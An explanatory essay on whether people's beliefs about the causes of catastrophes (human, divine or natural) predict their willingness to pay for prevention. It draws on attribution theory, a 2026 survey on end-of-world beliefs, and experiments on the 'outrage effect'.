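# Beliefs about the causes of catastrophe and public support for costly prevention

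## What counts as a cause, and what counts as a costly measure

Some people attribute great disasters to human action, others to nature, God or fate. Psychologists and political scientists study whether these beliefs affect how much people will give up to prevent a catastrophe, because governments that prepare for floods, epidemics or a warming climate depend on the public to accept taxes, restrictions or the loss of benefits. In UBC News' *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet argues that someone who thinks humans are causing the apocalypse through climate change will respond to environmental policy very differently from someone who thinks divine prophecy controls the end times.

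Consider two residents of a river town, Anna and Ben, who are equally afraid of a flood. Each puts the chance of it at 2% over the next ten years and expects to lose $50,000 if it comes. Anna thinks the danger comes from loggers who stripped the hills upstream. Ben thinks heavy rain comes in natural cycles. The town proposes to buy the hills, end the logging and replant, funded by a tax of $400 per household over the ten years. Anna might accept the tax and Ben refuse it, depending on what each means by a cause and what else each believes about the flood.

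### Causal attribution

A causal attribution is a person's belief about what brings an event about. Much of the theory comes from research on how students explain their exam results. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, argued that people compare causes on three dimensions: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person concerned), stability (whether it lasts), and controllability (whether someone could have controlled it). For a student who fails an exam, lack of effort and lack of aptitude are both internal causes, but she could have changed her effort, whereas her aptitude is lasting and outside her control.

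Weiner separated locus from control because an earlier and very popular scale by the psychologist Julian Rotter had combined them as "locus of control". A cause can also be under someone else's control. In a later review, Weiner (2018) gives the example of a student who fails because of noise that the student's roommates can control but the student cannot.

For catastrophes, locus means whether the cause lies within human society or outside it. A cause is anthropogenic if it is human action, theogenic if it is God or another supernatural force, and natural otherwise. It is easy to make a mistake similar to Rotter's here and assume that people can stop whatever people started. To avoid this, controllability from here on means how far people think anyone could prevent or reduce the harm, whatever its cause, which is slightly broader than Weiner's meaning. For example, the cause of an asteroid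 strike is uncontrollable in Weiner's sense because nobody willed the asteroid onto its path, but a spacecraft might still deflect it.

People who attribute a failure to a stable cause expect it to happen again and lose hope, whereas those who attribute it to a temporary cause can stay hopeful even if they can't control it. Weiner's example is a man whose date cancels because she has the flu. He can't do anything about the flu, but he can expect it to end. Similarly, in an epidemic, someone might think that no policy can stop the virus but that it will die out by summer. This person is optimistic but will still vote against a costly programme, so a survey question about hope is a poor substitute for one about control.

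Beliefs about the causes of disasters may be hard to study separately. In a study that Weiner discussed in 1985, Anderson had people rate 63 common causes of success and failure on the three dimensions, and the ratings correlated highly with one another. Weiner's explanation was that many of the causes people name are character traits, which tend to be both internal and lasting. If something similar holds for disasters, people who believe a disaster has a human cause will often also believe it can be controlled, and it will be hard to tell from a survey which of the two beliefs is associated with support for a tax.

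### Four questions in one word

Survey researchers often ask whether humans are "responsible" for a danger. A respondent could interpret this as a question about what caused the danger, who is to blame for it, who can stop it, or who should pay.

A person who causes harm is not to blame for it if they could not have known or acted otherwise. A traveller without symptoms who carries a new virus across a border is a cause of the epidemic, but few people would blame her. Weiner notes more generally that people do not usually assign blame for what they regard as uncontrollable.

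*Models of helping and coping* (Brickman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 1982) distinguishes four models by whether people are responsible for causing a problem and whether they are responsible for solving it. In the "moral" model, people are responsible for both and need only the right motivation. In the "compensatory" model, they did not create the problem but must solve it, and they need power to do so. In the "medical" model, they are responsible for neither and need treatment. In the "enlightenment" model, they created the problem but are unable or unwilling to solve it, and they need discipline. Brickman and colleagues had education, psychotherapy, law and welfare in mind, but the scheme fits public dangers well enough. It suggests that a citizen who thinks the public caused a danger and will never fix it voluntarily has a reason to favour compulsion over persuasion.

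The political scientist Shanto Iyengar brought a similar distinction into research on public opinion. In *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), he separated causal responsibility, or responsibility for creating a problem, from treatment responsibility, or responsibility for relieving it, and studied both for poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. Iyengar reports that people generally had negative views of those they held responsible for causing a problem and positive views of those they held responsible for treating it. A survey question that merges the two kinds of responsibility therefore combines a reason to view someone negatively with a reason to view them positively.

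Who should pay is another question. Anna may think that the loggers caused the danger, that the town can reduce it, and that the loggers should pay. Her belief in a human cause would then give her a reason to vote against the tax.

### Four dangers

An asteroid on course for Earth has a natural cause, and no one is to blame for it, but people might be able to deflect it if astronomers find it early. This case fits Brickman's compensatory model and is useful because it combines a natural cause with high controllability.

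Earthquakes are harder to classify because a geological fault produces the shaking, but many of the deaths come from collapsing buildings. Nobody can prevent the shaking, but owners can strengthen buildings and inspectors can reject unsafe ones. The same event can look natural and unstoppable or man-made and preventable, depending on whether a person is trying to explain the shaking or the deaths. This makes earthquakes a good test of the view that control matters more than cause.

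Suppose a new virus appears and people dispute whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. The answer matters a lot for blame, but much less for whether isolation or a vaccine would work against the virus now spreading. It also matters for preventing the next epidemic, because stricter laboratory rules would help if the virus came from a laboratory, and limits on the wildlife trade would help if it came from an animal. Even with an animal origin, human activity would be part of the cause if hunters and traders brought people and animals together.

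People who believe in a prophesied end see its cause as theogenic, and many consider it beyond human control. This is a form of fatalism, the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. People can also be fatalistic about human causes, for example if they are sure that humans will destroy themselves with nuclear weapons and that no treaty will prevent it. Some people who believe in a divine plan still feel they have influence, and Billet and his colleagues ask about divine causation and personal control separately. Believers may also regard the end as good. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people who think they have a personal role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate exposure to threats that distress others. One believer might therefore decline to support prevention because they think it cannot work, and another because they see less to prevent.

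### What counts as support

A costly measure here means a preventive measure that requires the people whose support the government seeks to give up money, freedom or benefits. A tax on somebody else does not qualify. Many pollsters ask only whether respondents favour "action", which respondents can support without agreeing to give anything up.

Researchers measure at least six things that newspapers tend to report as "concern" or "support":

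- perceived risk, meaning how likely or how severe a person thinks the danger is;
- tolerance of risk, meaning how much of the damage the person is prepared to live with;
- stated policy support, which is agreement with a proposal in a survey;
- willingness to pay, the largest sum a person says they would give, or does give, for a stated result;
- actual payment, in money or through a binding vote;
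- support for coercion, such as curfews, compulsory vaccination or martial law.

Perceived risk and support for action need not move together. *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project on public views of asteroids, pandemics, artificial intelligence and other extreme dangers, accordingly lists risk perceptions, the judged need for action and policy preferences as separate responses. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, by Billet and his colleagues, similarly treats perceived risk, tolerance of risk and support for extreme action as separate outcomes. Extreme action there means spending 10% of US GDP on a risk, imposing martial law, or overthrowing the government and social order. These measures would be very costly for society, but a respondent who supports martial law may expect it to restrain mostly other people.

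What people say and what they do can differ greatly. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, cites a May 2012 international Ipsos poll in which 8% of respondents named December of that year as the date of the apocalypse. The essay argues that few of them seem to have visited their relatives or taken out large loans that they would never have to repay. This is the writer's impression, and nobody appears to have followed up the respondents, but it is a good reason not to assume that people will act on their poll answers.

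### A simple formula

It helps to write down the considerations that might move Anna and Ben. The formula below is only a device for keeping the arguments apart. None of the researchers named here proposed it, and few people would do the sum in their heads. A measure is worth supporting, from one person's point of view, when

p × L × e + m − c > 0

Here p is the probability the person gives to the catastrophe and L is the loss if it happens. Response efficacy, e, is the share of the danger that the person thinks the measure would remove. The term m is the moral value, in money, that the person places on stopping a wrong, and c is the cost to that person.

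For each resident, p × L is 2% of $50,000, or $1,000. Suppose both accept the engineers' estimate that replanting would remove 30% of the danger. The protection is then worth $300 to each household, and the tax costs $400. Ben sees no wrong to stop, so his m is zero, his total is −$100, and he votes no. Anna would give $150 to see the logging end, apart from any protection it brings her, so her total is +$50 and she votes yes.

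In this scheme, willingness to pay is the cost at which the total is zero, which is $300 for Ben and $450 for Anna. The $150 gap is an example of the outrage effect, in which people are willing to pay more to correct a harm when people caused it than when nature did.

If the tax in the example were $2,000, both would refuse, and Anna's $150 would make no difference unless her moral concern grew with the size of the bill. If the town asked for donations instead of a tax, one household's gift would remove almost none of the danger, so e would be close to zero and m would have to account for nearly all of any willingness to give. Surveys that ask about a gift therefore measure something rather different from surveys that ask about a tax. m can also be negative, as it would be if Anna resented paying for damage that the loggers did.

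The formula assumes that people will trade a moral wrong against money, which some refuse to do, and it does not explain where each person's estimates come from.

### Three views of why cause might matter

The view that people pay more to stop harm caused by humans assumes that they mainly want to correct a wrong, over and above any wish to be safe. Attribution theory offers some support for the idea that judgments about fault work through emotion. Weiner and three colleagues pooled 39 studies of helping, with more than 8,000 participants, and found that beliefs about whether a person could have controlled the cause of their need affected help only through emotions. But people were less willing to help those whose need was their own fault, and anger had only a slight link with helping. In a catastrophe, the culprits and the victims may be different people or the same people, and the theory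 does not predict whether anger at the culprits makes anyone willing to pay for prevention.

According to the view that control matters more than cause, a causal belief affects support only through e. On this view, Anna supports the tax because she thinks loggers made the flood worse and infers that ending logging will work. With an e of 50%, no moral concern and the same tax, her total is +$100. Ben would also support the tax if someone persuaded him that replanting works that well, even if he still believed in natural cycles. This view fits Weiner's account, in which people look for causes because finding one may allow them to manage it.

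The third possibility is that causal beliefs mostly reflect politics. Anna may belong to the party that proposed the tax, and Ben to the party that opposes it. Each adopts their party's position on the tax and its explanation of the flood. In the formula, politics can shift p, e, m and even the perceived cost at the same time, so the causal belief and the vote can be correlated without either causing the other. The cost itself may also shape what people believe. Ben could dislike the tax first and then come to believe that natural cycles caused the flood. An EBSCO reference article summarises research on bystanders which suggests that when helping would demand a lot, a person may deny responsibility or decide that nobody needs help.

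Iyengar's evidence counts against the strongest form of this political view. In his 1989 study, judgments of responsibility affected opinions on all four issues independently of party, ideology, information and social position. But his participants came from one county in New York State, and none of the issues was a natural hazard or a future catastrophe. His earlier article, *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs* (1987), shows that the way television news frames an issue changes how people explain it. Party membership evidently does not fix causal beliefs, but these beliefs may still depend heavily on which broadcasts and politicians a person listens to.

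The three views predict different results in the same tests.

| Test | Cause works through moral value | Cause works only through response efficacy | Politics shapes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers change the stated cause but keep the danger and the remedy the same | Support is higher for the human cause | Support stays the same | Support changes little, unless the cause signals a party |
| Researchers say that the cause is human but the remedy barely works | Some support remains | Support collapses | Support follows the party's position |
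| Researchers compare people with the same politics | The link between cause and support remains | The link remains, but vanishes among people who also agree about control | The link mostly vanishes |

### How to read the statistics

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and researchers usually summarise it with a standardised coefficient. This is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in a predictor when the other predictors stay fixed. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose belief in a human cause has a coefficient of 0.20 on support for a tax, and support runs from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Someone whose belief in a human cause is one standard deviation stronger than another person's will score 0.3 points higher on support, on average (0.20 × 1.5). A coefficient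 of this size can describe a real pattern but is little help in predicting how any one person will vote.

"Variance explained" is how much of the variation between people in an outcome the predictors account for statistically. With a single predictor, it equals the square of the correlation (r), which ranges from −1 to 1. In the pooled studies of helping, seeing a need as controllable correlated with feeling anger at 0.52, so the two share about 27% of their variance. Sympathy and helping correlated at 0.39, so they share about 15%. Anger and helping correlated at −0.09, so they share less than 1%.

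Effects also shrink when they pass through intermediate steps. Weiner reports a correlation of −0.48 between controllability and sympathy. If we treat his figures as standardised coefficients, the path from controllability through sympathy to helping is −0.48 × 0.39, or about −0.19, and the path through anger adds roughly −0.05. The total of −0.23 corresponds to about 5% of the variance in helping, even though two of the links looked quite strong. If a belief about the cause of a catastrophe affects support through a feeling, its effect may well shrink in the same way.

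When an analysis includes several predictors, a reader cannot find the total variance explained by squaring each coefficient and adding the results, because overlapping predictors share some of the variance. The choice of which predictors to hold fixed matters even more. Suppose that believing in a human cause makes people think a danger is controllable, and that this makes them support a tax. An analyst who holds controllability fixed will then find a coefficient near zero for the causal belief, even though that belief led to the support. If the coefficient instead falls to near zero when the analyst holds politics fixed, that usually suggests that politics influenced both the causal belief and support for the tax, unless the causal belief had helped to form the person's politics. Researchers cannot distinguish these sequences using survey data from a single moment, which is why experiments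 that change only the stated cause are so valuable.

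## A survey of beliefs about the end of the world

*End of world beliefs are common*, by the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan, is probably the most direct test of whether beliefs about the causes of catastrophe are associated with support for extreme prevention. It appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in March 2026. For the main study, the psychologists asked 1,409 Americans when and how they thought the world would end, and how far they would go to deal with a danger such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

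Most earlier researchers had treated doomsday belief as a single thing, usually the belief that the end is near. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that Billet's team doubted that this belief makes people give up on the future, because doomsday movements have sometimes started revolutions and at other times waited passively. In an early version of their abstract, they described the possible responses as ranging "from passive comfort to revolutionary violence". They suspected that the response depends on what else people believe about the end, including who or what causes it and what comes afterwards.

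### The scale

The team first ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people, who were university students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. They used these studies to develop a questionnaire called the End of World Beliefs Scale, which has 25 items and measures five dimensions:

- perceived closeness, or how soon the end will come;
- anthropogenic causality, or whether humans will cause it;
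- theogenic causality, or whether God or another supernatural force will cause it;
- personal control, or how much influence the respondent has over it;
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

Because the scale measures human and divine causes separately, a person can score high on both, for example by expecting God to end the world through a nuclear war that people start. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), Muslim participants had the highest average scores on all five dimensions, including both kinds of cause. Nonreligious participants scored lowest on divine causation but about the same as everyone else on human causation. Belief in a human cause is therefore a poor indicator of whether someone is secular.

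Personal control is narrower than controllability, which covers what anyone could do about a danger. A woman who thinks governments could prevent a nuclear war, but that she has no say in it, would score low on personal control even though she thinks the danger is controllable. The scale doesn't measure her belief about governments, the kind of belief that matters most to whether she will support a public programme.

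The researchers also checked whether the five dimensions were just familiar traits under new names. StudyFinds reports that they were distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death. So people who expect God to end the world are not all fatalists in general, although they may be fatalistic about that event.

Respondents differ in what they mean by "the end". In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that some mean human extinction, some mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others mean a comet or solar flare that destroys the Earth. Two people with the same score may therefore have very different events in mind, and only the collapse or transformation of civilisation would leave survivors to enjoy a better world.

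### The main survey

The team carried out the main survey in mid-2025. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data so they couldn't later change the hypotheses to fit the results. The respondents were Catholics, Mainline Protestants, Evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Their average age was 50, and about a quarter were Black, Hispanic or Asian.

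*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world will end in their lifetime. This is only a rough guide to national opinion, because the researchers recruited for religious diversity and their sample may not match the country's mix of religions. StudyFinds compares the figure with national polls in which 29% to 39% of Americans said they were living in the end times, but someone could believe that the end times have begun without expecting the world to end in their lifetime. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 10% of US adults said that Jesus will definitely or probably return in their lifetime. The results evidently depend a lot on how the question is worded.

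After completing the scale, each respondent read about one of five categories of global risk, which the researchers took from the World Economic Forum and assigned at random. DW gives examples of each:

- economic, such as a debt crisis or the collapse of supply chains;
- environmental, such as natural disasters or a failure to limit climate change;
- geopolitical, such as nuclear war or the collapse of states;
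- societal, such as a global pandemic or the erosion of social cohesion;
- technological, such as artificial intelligence or disinformation.

The researchers randomly assigned only the danger each person read about. If people who read about geopolitical risks were keener on martial law than people who read about economic risks, the difference between the dangers would be the likely reason. But the researchers could not assign beliefs about God or humanity, so comparisons between people who hold different beliefs have the same difficulties as in any other survey.

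Respondents then reported how severe they thought the risk was and how much of its harm they would tolerate. They also reported whether they would support the three extreme actions: spending 10% of US GDP to address the risk, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order" (the paper's wording, quoted by Felton).

These three actions have little in common. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so the spending would come to about $3 trillion, or nearly $9,000 for every resident. Supporting it means accepting that cost, whereas a person who supports overthrowing the government may have wanted to do so anyway and may care little about the risk. If the researchers averaged the three answers, someone who supports the spending but strongly opposes the other two actions could get the same score as someone who supports overthrowing the government but opposes any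 spending. The university releases and press reports don't give results for each action, so it is unclear which one accounts for the associations.

None of the three measures is moderate, either. Billet told DW that people who see the end as God's plan are unwilling to take "costly and sometimes extreme actions", and UBC News reports that they were less likely to support "preventive measures". Both descriptions are broader than the questions described in the releases and press reports. Someone who objects to martial law during a pandemic might still pay a tax for vaccines.

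### Which beliefs went with which responses

The table combines results from Petrova and StudyFinds, which go through the dimensions one by one, and from the university releases. "Not stated" means that these accounts mention no association. The researchers may have found none, or the writers may have left it out.

| Higher score on | Perceived risk | Tolerance of risk | Support for extreme action |
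|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the end | Higher | Not stated | Higher |
| Human causation | Higher | Not stated | Accounts differ |
| Divine causation | Not stated | Not stated | Lower |
| Personal control | Not stated | Higher | Higher |
| Seeing the end as good | Not stated | Higher | Higher |

The result for closeness contradicts the idea that people who expect the end soon stop caring about the future. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet says these believers "care deeply" and their beliefs shape how they want to respond. But the survey doesn't show that they care about the long term, since people who expect a catastrophe within their lifetime have a selfish reason to want it stopped. In the formula p × L × e + m − c, they have a high p.

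Belief in divine causation was associated with less support for extreme action, but neither Petrova nor StudyFinds reports that it was associated with seeing less risk. If there was no such link, these respondents considered the dangers about as serious as other people did but were less willing to take drastic steps. A low e would explain this, because someone who thinks God has settled the outcome will expect human measures to achieve little. Billet suggests that such people may be less motivated to support policies when they believe the end times are in God's hands. But the survey apparently did not ask respondents how well they thought the extreme actions would work, and they may have had other reasons for their lower support, such as a religious objection to overthrowing a government.

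Respondents who felt more personal control were more willing to support extreme action. This fits the view that control matters more than cause, although other research on control addresses that view more directly.

### Does belief in a human cause go with extreme action?

UBC News and UC Irvine both report that people "who believed the end is near and that humans are causing it" saw more risk and supported more extreme action. Felton presents belief in a human cause alone as enough for greater support. Petrova links belief in a human cause only to perceived risk, and attributes greater support for extreme action to believing the end is near and to seeing it as good. StudyFinds likewise mentions only that people who blame humans see the dangers as more urgent and severe.

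The sentence in the university releases has at least three possible meanings. Each belief might be associated with both responses. The sentence might instead combine two results, with the belief that the end is close associated with both responses and the belief that humans will cause it associated only with perceived risk. Or it might describe people who hold both beliefs, in which case readers couldn't tell from it how people who hold only one of them respond.

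Petrova and StudyFinds are more specific and give details of the design and checks that the releases leave out, which is some reason to prefer their version. However, neither reports that the researchers looked for a link between human causation and extreme action and found none. None of these accounts gives the coefficients for human or divine causation on any of the three outcomes, so the point is unsettled.

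There may also be a weak link that is hard to detect. For illustration, if belief in a human cause had a coefficient of 0.20 on perceived risk, and perceived risk had a coefficient of 0.30 on support for extreme action, the indirect association would be 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.06. As a rough rule, a correlation can be distinguished from chance if it is larger than 2 divided by the square root of the sample size, which is about 0.05 for 1,409 people. An association of 0.06 could therefore easily be detected in one sample and missed in the next.

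The result may also depend on whether the researchers held personal control fixed, as they would have if they entered all five dimensions into one regression. Some people may feel they have influence over the end of the world because they think humans will cause it, so a coefficient near zero for human causation in that regression would not show that this belief doesn't matter.

The answer affects what the study implies about the view that people pay more to stop harm caused by humans. If belief in a human cause were associated only with perceived risk, people who blame humans would be more worried but no more willing to accept extreme measures. If it were also associated with support for extreme action, the result would fit that view, but it would fit the view about control equally well, because people may believe they can stop what humans are doing.

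### How strong the associations are

StudyFinds reports that end-of-the-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in perceived risk and about 16% of the variation in risk tolerance. It gives no figure for extreme action, the outcome that matters most here.

A figure of 15% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between people's actual answers and the answers predicted from their beliefs. This is fairly strong by the standards of survey research, but it describes all five dimensions together. If the dimensions were unrelated and contributed equally, each would account for 3%, or a coefficient of about 0.17. The real coefficients for human and divine causation could be larger or smaller.

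The researchers controlled for other traits that might explain the results. Petrova lists neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, and reports that the dimensions still predicted how people responded to the risks. StudyFinds describes a model that also included cultural worldviews, personal experience with the risk and community norms.

These checks count against the idea that causal beliefs merely reflect politics. So does a passage Felton quotes from the paper, which reports that political orientation and socioeconomic status each explain less than 6% of the variance in end-of-the-world beliefs (a correlation of about 0.24 at most). StudyFinds compares this figure with the 15% of variance in perceived risk that beliefs explain, and presents beliefs as stronger predictors than political affiliation. But the 6% figure limits how much of the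 variance in beliefs politics explains. A proper comparison would need the share of variance in perceived risk that politics explains, which StudyFinds doesn't give.

General conservatism is also a rough measure of political influence. Parties take positions on whether humans are warming the climate, but not usually on how the world will end. Politics could therefore be strongly related to beliefs about a particular danger even if it has little relation to the beliefs on Billet's scale.

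### Results for each kind of risk

The 1,409 respondents were split among five categories of risk, so about 280 people answered questions about each. The university releases and press reports pool the categories, so they give no separate result for technological risk.

Such a result would be imprecise anyway. By the same rough rule, a correlation among 280 people must be larger than about 0.12 to be distinguishable from chance. The researchers would need a difference of about 0.17 between two correlations to show that a belief matters more for technological risks than for, say, environmental ones, so a belief could matter twice as much in one category as in another without the researchers detecting it.

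The technological category also mixes different threats. A respondent who read about artificial intelligence and disinformation may have been thinking of machines that escape human control or of false stories on social media, and the case for martial law is rather different for each. The environmental category similarly combines natural disasters with climate change, which puts natural and human causes under one heading.

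### Why would people who welcome the end try to prevent it?

People who expected the end of the world to be good were more tolerant of risk and also more supportive of extreme action. Billet and his colleagues found the second result puzzling. In the formula, someone who welcomes a catastrophe has a low or even negative L, so protection is worth little to them and they should be less willing to accept costs.

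The result didn't change when the team accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. They had suspected that ideological extremism was behind it, since people with radical beliefs might both look forward to the end and favour radical measures. A tendency among some respondents to agree with strong statements could explain at most part of the result, because it should also have made believers in divine causation look more supportive of extreme action, and they were less supportive.

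The third extreme action, overthrowing the government and social order, may be part of the answer. Billet told DW that some respondents understand the end of the world as a transformation that leads to a utopia. They may see the overthrow more as the beginning of the end than as a way to prevent it. For them, c in the formula would be negative, because they regard the supposed cost as a benefit. If so, people who welcome the end should support the overthrow more than others do, but should not be more supportive of spending 10% of GDP. The researchers could test this by analysing each action separately.

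Some believers may also regard renewal as something to work towards. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of religion and climate attitudes, describes the evidence on end-times belief as mixed. It cites research on mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than outright destruction. People with this outlook could expect terrible things to happen and still feel a duty to fight them, which would give them a high m. StudyFinds reports that respondents who felt a personal stake in events, and those who viewed the end with acceptance, were more willing to tolerate risk and to support drastic responses.

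High tolerance of risk is easier to explain than support for extreme action. In *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), a set of five studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people without that belief. The researchers concluded that the belief protects people psychologically against the threat. In three of the studies, however, thoughts of "symbolic immortality" (living on through things such as one's children or work) made believers in a soul more resistant to scientific evidence for such a prediction. Resistance to a prediction is different from support for preventing it, so these studies help to explain why believers stay calm but not why they would back martial law.

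Part of the puzzle may come from how regression works. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to score high both on divine causation and on seeing the end as good, so the two beliefs probably overlap a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the beliefs correlate at 0.5, and that support for extreme action correlates only weakly with each, at −0.05 with divine causation and 0.10 with seeing the end as good. In a regression that includes both beliefs, the coefficients become −0.13 and 0.17. The second coefficient is larger than the raw correlation because the regression compares people who are equally convinced of divine causation but differ in whether they expect a good result.

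In this example, someone who is one standard deviation above average on both beliefs would be only 0.03 standard deviations above average in support for extreme action, because the two associations nearly cancel. The coefficient for divine causation therefore does not show that evangelicals or Muslims as a group oppose drastic prevention. The university releases and press reports do not compare the religious groups' support for extreme action.

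### Beliefs about the end and beliefs about a particular danger

The survey measured what people think will end the world, then asked about a danger that may be unrelated. For example, the researchers might have assigned economic risks to a man who expects humans to destroy themselves in a nuclear war. His high score on human causation would not show whether he blames a debt crisis on bankers, politicians or bad luck. Similarly, a woman who expects God to end the world may still be quite sure that people are responsible for disinformation. To test directly whether causal attribution affects support for prevention, researchers would have to ask about the cause of the danger that the preventive measure addresses.

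This mismatch probably weakens the associations, since a general belief only roughly predicts beliefs about particular dangers. It could also make them misleading. If people who blame humans for the end of the world are more suspicious of human institutions, they might see every global risk as severe, whatever its cause.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. People may see global risks as severe because they think humans are bringing about the end of the world. Or they may read alarming news about war and climate change, come to see these risks as severe, and conclude that humans will bring about the end. Either sequence would produce the same correlation.

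Billet's own examples suggest that believing humans cause a catastrophe does not always encourage people to act. He told UBC News that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. These young people presumably blame humans for climate change but have still become fatalistic. He also mentioned people who refused COVID-19 vaccines because they associated them with the Mark of the Beast, a sign of allegiance to evil in the biblical Book of Revelation. In that case, a religious belief about the end of the world, rather than a belief about who causes epidemics, made the vaccine seem dangerous.

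The results come from a narrow range of cultures. All participants lived in the United States or Canada, and those in the main survey were either nonreligious or belonged to Christianity, Judaism or Islam. The team directly tested the associations with risk only in the US survey. People who think of time as cyclical, as in many Asian and Indigenous religious traditions, may understand an ending very differently and respond to it differently.

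Similar research on pandemics gives a reason for caution about cause and effect. Across six studies, *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* found that people's general beliefs about the world were correlated with how threatening they considered a pandemic and whether they intended to protect themselves. But when the researchers tried to change these beliefs experimentally, perceptions and intentions stayed the same. The manipulations may have been too brief to shift such deep beliefs, or the beliefs may not have caused the attitudes.

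## The view that people pay more to stop harm caused by humans

Billet and his colleagues could only compare people who already held different beliefs. Other psychologists and economists have run experiments in which they describe the same harm to everyone and vary only its cause. Most of these experiments concern pollution, oil spills and accidents. Participants generally mind a harm more when humans caused it, but only some of the studies measured what they would pay.

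The best case for the view starts from the idea that a man-made disaster is a wrong as well as a loss. If loggers cause a flood by stripping a hillside, the people downstream lose their homes and suffer an injustice. Citizens who live nowhere near the river can object to the injustice and pay to end it. This could matter a great deal for preventing catastrophes, because any one taxpayer may have only a small chance of becoming a victim, and so little selfish reason to accept a large bill.

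At least three feelings could produce the outrage effect. Anger at a wrongdoer should be strongest when somebody else acted deliberately or carelessly. Guilt, or a sense of responsibility, should motivate people who contributed to the harm. People may also dislike artificial hazards. Someone who finds a chemical burn more horrible than an equally bad burn from a plant may pay more to avoid it even if nobody is to blame. In the formula p × L × e + m − c, anger and guilt would raise m, while a dislike of artificial hazards would raise L, because the same injury would feel like a greater loss.

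### What people say they would pay

Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment, and attributed the threats to either human or natural causes. People offered significantly more when the cause was human, but their paper, *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, describes the effect as "not large".

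The psychologists also doubted that the answers showed what people would really pay. Across 16 issues, the average sum people offered rose and fell with other measures of attitude, including a rating of how important the threat was. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, develop this argument with a study of 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Each visitor judged some of 37 public issues, such as the threat that pollution poses to the peregrine falcon. Some visitors stated a sum of money and others rated their political support for a remedy, and the two groups ranked the issues in much the same order (a correlation of 0.84). A larger sum for a human-caused harm may therefore express stronger disapproval, and the person might not actually pay the extra money.

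In an economic experiment in the Netherlands, Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2005) varied the cause of an environmental problem and found a statistically significant "outrage effect", meaning that people said they would pay more to address the problem when humans had caused it. As they point out in *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP values*, economists who apply utility theory usually assume that people care only about outcomes, not causes, so the result is hard to reconcile with the standard model.

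The economists also tried two ways of making the answers more realistic. One was "cheap talk", which usually means warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. The other was a "consequential" survey, in which respondents learn that their answers may affect a real decision. People stated lower sums under both methods, which suggests that ordinary surveys exaggerate willingness to pay. However, the sums could fall for both causes and still leave a gap between them.

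Bulte and colleagues found no evidence that "moral responsibility" matters. This makes guilt a less likely explanation than anger or a dislike of artificial hazards.

### Dislike of artificial hazards

People may pay more to stop harm caused by humans because they dislike it more. The experiments that best fit this explanation measured how bad people thought a harm was, not how much they would pay to stop it. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments in which people judged the same bad outcome more negatively when humans caused it. In a presentation, Siegrist (2018) gives the wording of one pair of scenarios. In one, a large amount of oil leaks into the sea from an oil platform. In the other, the oil seeps naturally through cracks in the seabed rock. More than 1,200 birds die in both.

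Neither text mentions carelessness, but readers may have assumed it because a platform leak sounds like somebody's mistake. The comparison therefore does not separate anger at an oil company from a dislike of human-made hazards.

In another of Siegrist and Sütterlin's comparisons, people received identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power but judged nuclear power more negatively. Humans build both, so human causation can't explain the difference. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute it to the "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people judge a risk by how it makes them feel. They also report that the cause of an outcome no longer predicted how people judged it once the analysis accounted for their feelings (full mediation). But feeling bad about dead birds is hardly separate from judging their deaths to be bad, so it isn't surprising that one accounts for the other.

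An online survey of 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, tested whether people dislike artificial hazards more than natural ones when they themselves would be injured. Participants compared ten pairs of equally severe misfortunes, such as a rash from poison ivy or from formaldehyde, and burns from lightning or from a downed power line. In nine of the pairs, more people considered the artificial version the more dangerous one. Over half the participants showed a statistically significant preference for natural misfortunes across the ten pairs, and none showed the reverse.

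A second group of 91 people rated the same pairs for outrage and responsibility. The man-made version provoked more outrage in seven of the ten pairs, but the preference for natural misfortunes remained when the researchers controlled for outrage and for the responsibility of victims and perpetrators. Ten pairs make for a weak test, but the result suggests that people would dislike a man-made danger somewhat more than a natural one even if they had nobody to be angry with.

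### Deaths from terrorism and natural disasters

Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* describes research in which Viscusi, an economist, had a nationally representative sample of Americans choose between policies that would prevent different kinds of deaths. They valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster.

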